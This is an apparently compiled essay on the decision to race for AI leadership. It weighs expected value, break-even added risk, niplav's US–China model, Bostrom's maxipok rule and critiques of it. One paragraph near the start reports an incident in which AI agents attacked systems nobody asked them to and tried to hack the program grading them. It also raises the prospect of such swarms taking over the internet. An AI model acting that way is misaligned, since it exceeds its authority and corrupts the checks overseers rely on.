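# Risk aversion, maxipok and moral uncertainty in deciding whether to race for a preferred AI winner

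## Racing for a preferred winner: the choice and the expected-value test

Companies in the United States and China are competing to build AI systems that match or exceed human experts at nearly all intellectual work, including designing better AI. Many people in the field expect that whoever builds such systems first will gain enormous economic and military power, and perhaps a lasting influence over how humanity governs itself. Many of the same people think the technology could escape human control or kill on a vast scale. A government or company that holds both beliefs, and thinks it would use the power better than its competitors, has to decide whether to speed up. Doing so would make it more likely to get there first but leave less time to make the systems safe, while going slower would increase the chance that somebody worse gets there first.

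The *preferred side* is the actor whose victory the decision-maker thinks would lead to a better future, and the *rival* is the actor who may win instead. *Racing* means speeding up to raise the preferred side's chance of winning. *Holding back* means going slower to lower the chance of an *existential catastrophe*, which is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. In most of the public debate, the preferred side is the United States, often with its democratic allies, and the rival is China under the Chinese Communist Party. The same reasoning applies within a country. Even a well-intentioned head of an AI company has a motive to finish before a competitor whose ethics they distrust.

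An AI catastrophe could come about in two broad ways. Developers might lose control of systems that have goals of their own (misalignment), or the systems might do exactly what their owners want, and the owners might want something terrible (misuse). Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *The AGI alignment tradeoff*, argue that both dangers are severe and that they are in tension, though they think some ways of aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board) need not increase misuse. The same tension arises in the argument about racing, because someone who mainly fears misuse has reason to get the technology quickly to people who would use it well, while someone who mainly fears misalignment has reason to slow everyone down, including those people.

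Developing AI faster tends to make it less safe. It takes time to test a model for hidden flaws and work out what goes on inside it, and a developer in a hurry will tend to patch each problem in the quickest way that works. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that progress had become drastically faster since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The essay also describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet. He estimates that slowing down to allow an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly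 reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying their failures.

### Competition and caution

The bluntest argument for racing is that the rival is the main danger. The day after attending Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America had to win the AI war. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports both statements and argues that the story serves the people who tell it. If Andreessen is right, there is hardly a dilemma, because moving fast does little harm when the technology itself is fairly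 safe.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper, makes a more careful case, because the company accepts that AI is dangerous whoever builds it. It starts by claiming that the political system in which the most capable AI first appears will shape the rules for everybody else. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people willing to carry out surveillance and arrests, and powerful AI may remove that limit on repression. The paper then describes two versions of the year 2028. In one, Washington has tightened its controls on advanced chips and disrupted "distillation", which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to copy its abilities. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the norms. In the other, Washington has done neither. Chinese models trail by only a few months, China puts them to use faster, and the Communist Party gains in automated repression, cyber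 operations and influence over countries that rely on its cheap data centres.

Anthropic recommends building a long lead over the rival. It warns that a neck-and-neck contest would press firms on both sides to release models without prudent checks, and would make governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Most of the measures it asks for would slow the rival without speeding up the preferred side. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar argument in *The free world must prevail*, part of Situational Awareness. He argues that every month of lead matters for safety, and that the greatest danger is a tight race in which both sides abandon caution. On this view, winning and safety go together, provided the leader is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead.

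The leader may not have that margin. Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk from an estimated 12 to 14 months to roughly two or three. A side that is ten weeks ahead cannot spend a year on safety and stay ahead. According to the same analysis, the race has no clear finish line, because AI development is continuous and competitors can copy the leader. America's monopoly on nuclear weapons, for example, lasted just four years. Anthropic likewise objects to the word "race" because there is no line after which one side has conclusively won. "Winner" is therefore a simplification for whichever side ends up with most of the say over how the world develops.

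The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole approach. He argues against what Amodei, in earlier writing, called the entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear advantage in powerful AI by scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries, turns that advantage into military superiority, and offers a share of the benefits to countries that support it. Tegmark argues that if the West does this, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. Supporters of the entente could accept that, but they dispute his premise that humanity is closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. On that premise, Tegmark calls the contest a suicide race, because both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. He would have each country keep developing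 "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals, and forbid AGI until its makers can offer quantitative safety guarantees like those regulators already demand for jet engines and nuclear reactors. He argues that countries would adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft.

The strength of this objection depends on how likely loss of control is. If it is nearly certain, it hardly matters who wins. If the chance is 10%, winning has a real and possibly huge benefit, as one critic of the phrase "suicide race" pointed out. The same critic agreed that no developer should take such a gamble on its own authority. Two people can agree that a lasting dictatorship is likely if humans keep control of AI and the wrong side wins, but still disagree about racing because they differ on whether humans will keep control.

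The usual names for the two attitudes come from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?*. In the "competition" frame, the most important question is who leads in developing transformative AI, because those governments and companies will make many of the crucial decisions afterwards. In the "caution" frame, many of the worst outcomes come from developing it too fast or too recklessly. Karnofsky ranks four ways the transition could go. Misaligned AI is the worst. Second worst is a world in which humans control their AI but rival coalitions race or fight one another, which could end with a single regime entrenched across much of the galaxy. Negotiated rules are better, and the best outcome is enough coordination to put off irreversible steps while people reflect on what they want. Karnofsky allows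 for exceptions, since a contest between coalitions that gave power to people who deliberately inflict suffering could be worse than misaligned AI.

Karnofsky puts serious weight on both frames but expects people to overrate competition, because helping the good guys beat the bad guys is more stirring than helping everyone avoid an impersonal accident, and speeding up one's own side is exciting and lucrative. He adds that people tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are. He thinks the right weighting depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be, which experts disagree about widely. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people who work on long-term AI risk, respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment failures would drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%.

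Few of the people involved now stand wholly in one camp. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he wants the whole industry to slow down. Anthropic has delayed some of its own training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), published on 30 November. Weighing the value of slowing down against the reduced chance of winning requires numerical estimates of both.

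### A running example

The standard way to weigh such a gamble is to calculate its *expected value* by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The right comparison is between racing and whatever else the preferred side could do. As *Counter considerations on AI arms races* makes clear, a race can leave both sides worse off in absolute terms, so expecting to finish ahead of its rival is not enough reason for the preferred side to race.

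Suppose there are three possible outcomes. The future has a value of 1 if the preferred side wins, 0 if there is an existential catastrophe, and *v* if the rival wins, where *v* is initially 0.6. For someone who maximizes expected value, the rival's victory is then exactly as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of the preferred side's victory and a 40% chance of catastrophe. Many people who talk about winning at all costs would, on reflection, set *v* lower, and others would set it much higher.

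In this illustrative example, racing carries an 18% chance of catastrophe and, if none happens, a 70% chance that the preferred side wins. Holding back carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and, if none happens, a 40% chance that the preferred side wins. These numbers are not estimates for the United States, China or any company, and they already account for the rival's response. Multiplying them gives the following chances.

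| | Catastrophe (value 0) | Rival wins (value 0.6) | Preferred side wins (value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18% | 24.6% | 57.4% |
| Holding back | 10% | 54% | 36% |

Write *c* for the probability of catastrophe and *w* for the preferred side's chance of winning if there is none. The expected value of either option is

(1 − *c*) × [*w* + (1 − *w*) × *v*]

With the numbers above, this comes to:

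Racing: 0.82 × (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.6) = 0.82 × 0.88 = 0.722

Holding back: 0.90 × (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.6) = 0.90 × 0.76 = 0.684

Racing has the higher expected value, by a little under 0.04, even though it nearly doubles the chance of catastrophe. In the table of probabilities, switching from holding back to racing lowers the chance of the middle outcome, the rival's victory, by 29.4 percentage points. Of these, 21.4 points go to the preferred side's victory, which is worth 0.4 more, and 8 points go to catastrophe, which is worth 0.6 less. This adds 0.086 to the expected value and subtracts 0.048.

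Whether to race depends on *v*, because a better rival future makes each gain from racing smaller and each loss bigger. Gains and losses balance when 0.214 × (1 − *v*) equals 0.08 × *v*, or when *v* is about 0.73. At these risks, racing has the higher expected value only if the rival's future is less than about 73% as good as the preferred side's. Expected value alone is therefore enough reason to hold back for anyone who thinks a rival-led world would be, say, four fifths as good.

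### The break-even added risk

The same arithmetic can answer a more practical question: how much extra danger is a better chance of winning worth? The *break-even added risk* is the increase in the probability of catastrophe at which racing and holding back come out equal. Let *c* now stand for the probability of catastrophe when holding back, *h* for the preferred side's chance of winning when it holds back, and *r* for its chance when it races. Setting the two expected values equal and solving for the added risk gives

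break-even added risk = (1 − *c*) × (*r* − *h*) × (1 − *v*) / [*r* + (1 − *r*) × *v*]

The numerator is the gain from racing, which is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by how much better the outcome is if the preferred side wins. The denominator is what a catastrophe would destroy, which is the average value of a future in which the preferred side has raced and humanity has survived. With the example's figures, the formula is 0.27 × (1 − *v*) / (0.70 + 0.30 × *v*).

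| Value of the rival's victory (*v*) | Expected value of racing (18% risk) | Expected value of holding back (10% risk) | Break-even added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.795 | 0.846 | 2.8 points |
| 0.8 | 0.771 | 0.792 | 5.7 points |
| 0.6 | 0.722 | 0.684 | 12.3 points |
| 0.3 | 0.648 | 0.522 | 23.9 points |
| 0 | 0.574 | 0.360 | 38.6 points |
| −1 | 0.328 | −0.180 | no limit |

Racing adds 8 points of risk in the example, so it passes the test wherever the last column shows more than 8. Someone who thinks the rival nearly as good as the preferred side should accept less than 3 extra points of catastrophe risk for a much better chance of winning, while someone who thinks the rival's victory worthless should accept nearly 39. Karnofsky's worry about overconfidence matters here because a decision-maker who puts *v* at 0.3 when it is really 0.8 will tolerate about four times as much added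 risk as the facts justify. The last row shows the result for someone who thinks the rival's victory as bad as the preferred side's would be good. Holding back then has a negative expected value, which is worse than certain catastrophe at 0, so racing passes the test however much risk it adds.

The difference between *r* and *h* matters just as much as *v*, which disputes about racing often concern, and it is easier to investigate. In the example, holding back cuts the chance of winning from 70% to 40%. If it cut that chance only to 60%, with *v* still at 0.6, the break-even added risk would fall from 12.3 points to 4.1, below the 8 points that racing adds. Racing fails the test once a side that holds back keeps a better than even chance of winning.

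There is some reason to think the United States could hold back without giving up much. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, assumes that slowing down is good for safety and asks how much it would harm national security. By its account, America's main advantage is computing power, by about nine to one, while its research lead is only a few months. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore match its rival's pace with part of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. Haste can also cause delays. Parrack lists failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and points out that a research lead is of little use if a foreign state can steal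 it overnight. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar view, estimating that a set of concrete safety demands would together affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%. That figure is not a probability of winning, but if holding back did lower the chance of winning by only two points, from 70% to 68%, the break-even added risk would be below one percentage point.

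These estimates apply to a country with a large advantage in computing power, and to measured slowdowns. They would not apply to a preferred side that starts level or behind. They also depend on the advantage in computing power turning into an advantage in AI, and the narrowing gap reported by Asia Society casts doubt on that.

Aschenbrenner's argument is instead about how much risk racing adds. If speeding up now turns a tight race into a comfortable lead, and the leader then uses that lead to work on safety, racing may add much less than 8 points and could even lower the total risk. Cold Takes also allows that a cautious person may want haste now so that one country can take its time later. But the leader would then have to slow down, which will be hard if it believes its rival is close behind.

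The trade-off may look more favourable to a single company than to a country. If one developer slows down, others carry on, and the disaster it hoped to prevent may happen anyway. One participant in the debate suggested that a developer might, on these grounds, estimate that going faster adds 0.03 percentage points of catastrophe risk for each 1% it adds to the developer's share of the future. In the running example, racing adds 8 points of risk for a 30-point better chance of winning, or about 0.27 per point, and the break-even rate at a *v* of 0.6 is about 0.41. At 0.03, racing would pass the test unless the rival was almost exactly as good as the preferred side. But every competitor can make the same calculation, and their small additions to the risk add up.

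### niplav's model of a US–China race

The pseudonymous writer niplav built a Monte Carlo model of a race between the United States and China, trying to replace illustrative numbers with considered guesses. A Monte Carlo model draws each uncertain quantity from a range of possible values many thousands of times and averages the results. On niplav's scale, extinction has a fixed value of 0, and a future in which an international consortium builds advanced AI without time pressure has an average value of 1. The table below lists the other central assumptions, and its last column is the product of the two before it.

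| Who builds advanced AI first | Average risk of catastrophe | Average value if none | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| International consortium | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, with the US not racing | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |

niplav also ranked an American victory without a race just above an American victory in one, and placed every one of these futures far above extinction. The high marks for a Chinese-led future rest on several considerations. Extinction is probably very bad by comparison. All governments would probably do poorly at guiding humanity's long-term expansion into space, and American officials in charge of advanced AI might well seize power for themselves. And which country led the transition may matter little in the very long run. China starts about one year behind in the model, but the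 uncertainty about when anyone will succeed is so wide that China often finishes first.

Racing scored slightly better than not racing, with an average value of 0.754 against 0.722, which niplav had not expected. Racing also had a lower variance (0.12 against 0.16), so in this model risk aversion would not obviously favour holding back. niplav also considered a third option, in which the United States stays out of the race and tries to persuade China to join the consortium. This scored 0.748 with a 10% chance of success, slightly below racing, and 0.774 with a 20% chance, above it. niplav tested only those two probabilities, but the averages in the table imply that persuasion and racing score equally at about 12%.

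Racing won in niplav's model because it led to a better future while adding almost no risk of catastrophe. Its supporters usually give a different reason. The published averages imply that the United States wins about 53% of the simulated races. Combining its 10% risk with China's 20% gives an overall risk of roughly 15%, the same as when the United States stays out, because the greater safety of an American project offsets the greater danger of racing. On the running example's scale, niplav's Chinese-led futures have a *v* of 0.84 or more, which is too high for racing to pass the test if it adds 8 points of risk.

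Readers challenged these assumptions. One thought that a Chinese project under no pressure would be less likely to cause a catastrophe than an American project in a race. niplav put the risk from such a Chinese project at 15%, but if it is below about 11%, the model favours not racing instead. This reader had built a similar model, found that racing was bad, and could get a different answer only by contorting the inputs. Another objected that niplav had assumed the conclusion by treating success at alignment as mostly a matter of how hard the problem is, when races favour the contestants who put the least effort into safety. niplav replied that the model does account for effort, since the consortium's risk is only 2%. niplav's personal estimates of the risk were much higher, at about 60%, mostly from races, and about 45% without one, but the model used lower figures to suit the median reader.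 With niplav's personal estimates and the model's values, racing scores about 0.35 and not racing about 0.47.

Another criticism was that the model assumes China always develops advanced AI first if the United States does not race, although a country can slow down and still win, and its rival may slow down as well. This assumption matters a great deal, because a 24% chance of a careful American victory would make not racing as good as racing, even if that victory were worth no more than a hurried one. niplav accepted that such intermediate courses exist, but did not know how to model them or the two sides' reactions to each other. The model also drew the two countries' timelines independently, although both depend on how hard advanced AI is to build. This technical criticism mattered less, since the results barely changed when niplav linked the timelines.

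Some readers doubted the exercise was worth doing, because so many inputs were guesses and a plain ranking of the outcomes might have been more honest. niplav answered that a ranking alone can't settle a choice between gambles, which also requires probabilities. Several others said the model left out the policy they favoured. One reader supposed that few advocates of a pause would want the United States to stop while China carried on. An advocate of an international project argued that such a project doesn't compete with racing, because a country can keep developing AI while it negotiates and slow down once the other side signs. The advocate added that a promise never to compete would give China less reason to sign.

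## The maxipok rule and whether a rival's victory counts as a catastrophe

The expected-value test needs a figure for how good the world would be if the rival won, and people who agree about everything else can still give almost any figure. *Maxipok*, a rule from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, seems not to need one. The rule is to "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", which means "any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) introduced the rule, and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) restated it in these words with a fuller argument.

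Under maxipok, a mediocre future counts as much as an excellent one, as long as both avoid catastrophe. Bostrom calls maxipok a kind of satisficing rule, one that looks for a good enough outcome. It differs from maximin, which ranks options only by their worst possible result.

### The argument from astronomical stakes

Bostrom's case for the rule starts from the number of people who could live in the future. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there is room for about 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom considers the 10¹⁶ figure conservative because it leaves out settlements in space and minds that run on computers. Including them raises the estimate to at least 10⁵² lives. He also cites Derek Parfit, who thought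 that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is much smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone, because most of history could still happen after the 99% war.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) uses similar reasoning to argue that a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being should put safety far ahead of speed, even though each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

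This argument removes one reason to race, which is to enjoy the benefits of AI sooner. In the running example, racing adds 8 percentage points of risk, and avoiding that risk would be worth a delay of 80 million years. The argument gives much less reason to think that it doesn't matter who wins. If the rival's victory made the whole future just 1% worse, the loss would be equivalent to 10¹⁴ lives on the conservative estimate. When the future is this large, any permanent difference is enormous, including a difference in quality. To accept maxipok because the stakes are astronomical, one must also believe that permanent differences short of catastrophe are small, or that nobody can do much about them.

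Bostrom calls maxipok "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion" and accepts that there are moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. He meant it to help altruists set priorities, because he feared they would spread their limited efforts over projects that feel good but achieve little. The rule works well for a donor choosing between such a project and preventing extinction. It is harder for a government to apply when deciding whether to race, because both racing and not racing may permanently shape the future.

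Following maxipok does not always mean going slowly, either. In 2002 Bostrom thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, because it would help people manage other dangers such as self-replicating nanotechnology. The 18% and 10% in the running example therefore have to cover every existential risk, including any that humanity faces while it waits for AI. If waiting added 8 percentage points of existential risk from engineered pandemics, for example, holding back would be no safer than racing.

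### Four kinds of existential catastrophe

Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes using technological maturity, a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum.

| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | An engineered virus kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable world regime blocks further technological change |
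| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" | Machines without consciousness replace all conscious beings |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, then loses them for good | A hostile alien civilization conquers it |

A rival that won the AI race would probably want to keep developing technology, so if its victory is a catastrophe, it is most likely a flawed realization. Such a future is dismal, in that it contains only a small part of the value it could have had, and irremediable, in that nobody can feasibly fix the flaw later. Historians could in principle establish that humanity had died out or stagnated without deciding what makes life worthwhile, but to establish that a future was dismal they would first need a view about what has value. For example, a rich civilization of unconscious machines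 has no value to someone who thinks that only experience matters, but perhaps has some to someone who values knowledge for its own sake.

Even the standard AI disaster requires the same judgment. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, so an AI that killed everyone and built its own civilization would not strictly have caused human extinction. His earlier paper lists badly programmed superintelligence both among the causes of extinction and among the flawed futures. Most people would call the result a catastrophe under either classification, and it counts as one in the running example.

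Bostrom judges whether a future is dismal by comparing it with what humanity could have achieved, so even a future without misery can count as dismal. The author of *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* wants the United States to lead in AI, but tentatively expects average welfare in a future led by the Chinese Communist Party to be fairly high. Superintelligent AI might run a planned economy without repeating disasters like the Great Leap Forward, and a government that nobody could overthrow might have less reason to police speech. But the author also expects such a future to miss most of the value available, because the best futures may depend on moral discoveries that a pluralistic society is more likely to make. One reader of the essay was torn and leaned, if anything, towards the Chinese-led future. A rival's victory that led to a comfortable and peaceful world might therefore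 count as an existential catastrophe for someone who shares the author's view, but not for someone who judges a society by how well its members live.

### The rule in the running example

If the rival's victory is an OK outcome, maxipok seeks only to avoid the catastrophe in the first column of the running example. Holding back has a 90% chance of avoiding it and racing has an 82% chance, so maxipok favours holding back. It would do so however small the added risk from racing, because it gives no weight to which side wins. If the rival's victory is itself an existential catastrophe, the only OK outcome is the preferred side's victory, which has a 57% chance with racing and 36% with holding back. Maxipok then favours racing, and would do so until racing added nearly 39 percentage points to the risk of the first-column catastrophe.

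Maxipok does not by itself favor safety over victory. The decision-maker must first decide whether the rival's victory counts as a catastrophe, and that decision settles what the rule recommends. Two officials could both endorse maxipok and accept the same probabilities, yet give opposite advice because they classify the rival's victory differently.

Few people can be certain about the classification. Let *q* be the probability that a rival's victory would turn out to be an existential catastrophe, and assume for now that the preferred side's victory would not. The chance of an OK outcome is then

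Racing: 0.82 − 0.246 × *q*

Holding back: 0.90 − 0.54 × *q*

| Chance that a rival's victory is a catastrophe (*q*) | OK outcome if racing | OK outcome if holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.0% | 90.0% |
| 10% | 79.5% | 84.6% |
| 27.2% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| 40% | 72.2% | 68.4% |
| 100% | 57.4% | 36.0% |

Racing is the better choice when *q* exceeds about 27%. This threshold is the added risk of catastrophe divided by the reduction in the rival's chance of winning, here 8 percentage points divided by 29.4. It depends heavily on the odds of winning. If the preferred side still had a 60% chance of winning without racing, racing would cut the rival's chance by only 11.4 points, and *q* would have to exceed 70%.

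The 27% threshold is equivalent to the expected-value threshold from the running example, where racing had the higher expected value when *v*, the value of the rival's victory, was below about 0.73. If every possible future is worth either 1 or 0, a rival's victory with a 27% chance of being worthless has an expected value of 0.73. More generally, when all OK outcomes are equally good and all catastrophes equally bad, maximizing expected value is the same as maximizing the probability of an OK outcome, which is the maxipok rule.

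Maxipok and expected value can favour different choices when a future can be worth something between nothing and full value. The running example's *v* of 0.6 could describe someone who gives the rival a 60% chance of building a world as good as the preferred side's and a 40% chance of ruining everything. It could also describe someone who is sure that the rival's world would be 60% as good. Expected value favours racing in both cases. Maxipok favours racing in the first case, where *q* is 40%, but holding back in the second, unless losing 40% of the future's value counts as a catastrophe.

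Maxipok also does not distinguish among catastrophes, so a world of endless torture and a lifeless planet both count as not OK. Bostrom acknowledges, however, that one existential catastrophe can be worse than another, and that a catastrophe could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

### Dictatorships that last and dictatorships that end

Advocates of racing most often fear a stable world dictatorship. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a critique of maxipok, counts permanent entry into a global totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe, but also points out that a dictator whose rule was perfectly secure might want to maximize the good, the bad, or anything in between. Permanence means that the regime's flaws can't be fixed, but whether the regime is dismal depends on how the ruler uses the power.

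An estimate of *q* therefore has two parts, the chance that the rival's rule would be permanent and the chance that permanent rule would waste most of the future. A decision-maker who puts the first at 50% must put the second above 54% for *q* to exceed 27%. Arguments for racing often rely on evidence of repression today, which is better evidence of how a regime would behave than of how long it would last. Bostrom suggests that ubiquitous surveillance and chemical manipulation of the brain might make a regime impossible to overthrow, but he gives no probability.

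Few outcomes are certain to be permanent. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) gives the example of a totalitarian world government that has about a 1% chance of being overthrown, and considers two main ways to classify such cases. If a catastrophe is whatever in fact destroys most of the future's value, the takeover has about a 99% chance of being one. If a catastrophe is whatever destroys most of the future's *expected* value, the takeover is one from the start, and a later overthrow would be an equally large piece of good fortune. Greaves leans towards a definition in terms of expected value. The first definition makes it easier to compare racing with holding back, because any doubt about permanence can be included directly in *q*.

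Greaves also considers a dictatorship that AI has secretly made impossible to remove, while a resistance movement remains hopeful. In Greaves's view, the catastrophe happens at the takeover, not when people discover the truth. For a government deciding whether to race, this means that a regime could be permanent even if it has visible opponents and reform seems possible.

Suppose the rival's regime is as harsh as its critics expect but liberalizes after a century, and its successors can do everything the preferred side could have done. By Bostrom's standard, this is an OK outcome. He classed a worldwide Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as "endurable", though "extremely horrible", because humanity could eventually recover. In the 2013 paper, a delay of several million years still counts as brief. At the exchange rate of ten million years of delay per percentage point of risk, avoiding a century's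 delay would justify adding only a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. Counting the suffering as well makes little difference, because even 20 billion people living wretchedly under the regime would make up two millionths of the 10¹⁶ lives in the conservative estimate.

Many people will find that conclusion hard to accept, which gives them a reason to reject either maxipok or its underlying assumption that a life matters equally whenever it occurs. The conclusion also holds only if the regime has no irreversible effects. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists decisions that advanced AI could make permanent, including the legal rights of digital minds and the division of resources in space. If the regime settled these badly, free elections held afterward would come too late to correct them.

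Nobody deciding whether to race will know which kind of regime to expect. The essay on a Chinese-led future suggests that rulers with nothing to fear might loosen day-to-day repression, but it also notes that authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed control even when firmly entrenched. A regime that becomes more comfortable to live under may still hinder the discoveries that the essay's author thinks the best futures need.

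### When the preferred side builds the dismal future

So far the preferred side's victory has counted as a sure success, which is a generous assumption. In Bostrom's account of a repressive world government, the danger comes from any small group that controls the first superintelligence and imposes its peculiar values on everyone else. That description could also fit a group in a democracy. A reader of *China won't win the AI race* made a similar point about the United States, doubting that democratic leaders would give up the chance to make their power permanent, since politics already selects them for seeking power.

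Good intentions would not remove the risk. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a dismally flawed future that seemed the best possible at the time. A well-meaning democracy could make this kind of mistake by handing the world to machines it wrongly believed were conscious.

Let *p* be the probability that the preferred side's victory turns out to be an existential catastrophe. Racing then gives the better chance of an OK outcome only if

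1 − *q* is less than about 0.73 × (1 − *p*)

Under maxipok, racing is the better choice only if the rival's chance of producing an OK future is less than 73% of the preferred side's chance. The threshold for *q* is therefore 27% if *p* is zero, about 42% if *p* is 20%, and about 64% if *p* is 50%. If the two sides are equally likely to ruin the future, racing is the worse choice at any *p* below 100%, because it adds risk and improves nothing. Supporters of racing therefore need to show that the rival is considerably more dangerous than their own side, not just that it is dangerous.

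Both sides could also fail Bostrom's standard. Suppose the preferred side would achieve 5% of what is possible and the rival 3%. In the running example *v* is still 0.6, because its scale sets the preferred side's victory at 1. But both futures fall far short of what humanity could have achieved, so neither racing nor holding back has any chance of an OK outcome. Maxipok then gives no reason to choose between them, even though the preferred side's victory would produce two thirds more value than the rival's.

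### How much loss is drastic?

The definition of existential catastrophe refers to a "drastic" loss of potential, and any line between drastic and merely serious losses looks arbitrary. Greaves accepts this vagueness on the grounds that the concept itself is vague. For a formal definition based on the loss of a large fraction of expected value, Greaves suggests that the fraction might be 90%, but 50% would also be reasonable.

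This kind of vagueness is harmless in many conversations about existential risk, but how we resolve it can determine whether to race. The benchmark is again the preferred side's victory, and we assume the decision-maker knows how good the rival's future would be.

| Value of the rival's victory (*v*) | Maxipok, if losing over 50% is a catastrophe | Maxipok, if losing over 90% is a catastrophe | Expected value |
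|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Race | Race | Race |
| 0.3 | Race | Hold back | Race |
| 0.6 | Hold back | Hold back | Race |
| 0.8 | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |

With the line at 50%, lowering *v* from 0.51 to 0.49 turns an 8-point advantage for holding back into a 21-point advantage for racing, while racing's lead in expected value grows only from 0.064 to 0.070. Such a small change in someone's opinion of the rival should not have such a large effect on policy.

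Uncertainty about *v* smooths out the jump, but the choice of line matters just as much. If someone thinks every value of *v* from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a line at 50% gives them a *q* of 50%, which favours racing. Moving the line to 90% lowers *q* to 10%, which favours holding back, even though their beliefs about the rival haven't changed.

Maxipok gives no weight to losses below the threshold for an existential catastrophe, wherever that threshold is set. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction by terrorists from 1% to zero but make the future permanently 5% worse through authoritarian control and a loss of moral diversity. Maxipok favours the world government because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe. Maximising expected value favours doing without it, since the future's expected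 value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it.

A defender of maxipok can reply that the exact position of the line hardly matters if very few possible futures lie near it. Bostrom has similarly described the concept of existential risk as most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the claim that likely scenarios divide in this way, which it calls *Dichotomy*.

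## Whether surviving futures differ enough for the winner to matter

If every future without an existential catastrophe were about equally good, it would hardly matter who won the race. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that surviving futures could differ a great deal, and that people alive now can affect which one comes about. They think maxipok depends on Dichotomy, the assumption that nearly all possible futures fall into two clusters, one worth close to nothing and the other worth some very high amount, and that nothing anyone does can move the outcome outside those clusters.

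Dichotomy implies maxipok only with two further assumptions, both of which MacAskill and Assadi grant. People must be able to change the chance of landing in the bad cluster, and the differences within each cluster must be tiny compared with the gap between the two. If both hold, nearly all the good an action can do for the long-term future comes from making the bad cluster less likely.

The winner of a race could still matter a great deal if Dichotomy were true, because the rival might be much more likely to end up in the bad cluster. But Dichotomy rules out a rival future that is reliably 60% as good as the preferred side's. Anyone who accepts Dichotomy therefore has to express a low opinion of the rival as a probability of catastrophe if the rival wins. In the running example, that probability must exceed 27% before racing is the better choice.

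In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord represents humanity's future as a curve of value over time, so the area under the curve is its total value. Extinction cuts the curve short, while a bad winner lowers it. A comment on *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* points out that the length of the future may well be nearly all-or-nothing, since humanity will probably either die out within a thousand years or last for billions, whereas the future's average quality could lie anywhere between the best possible and the worst. Focusing on drastic changes therefore makes more sense when trying to extend the future than when trying to improve its quality.

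### Existential impact and trajectory impact

To compare the two kinds of change, *Beyond Existential Risk* splits the effect of an action into two parts:

ΔEV_x = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

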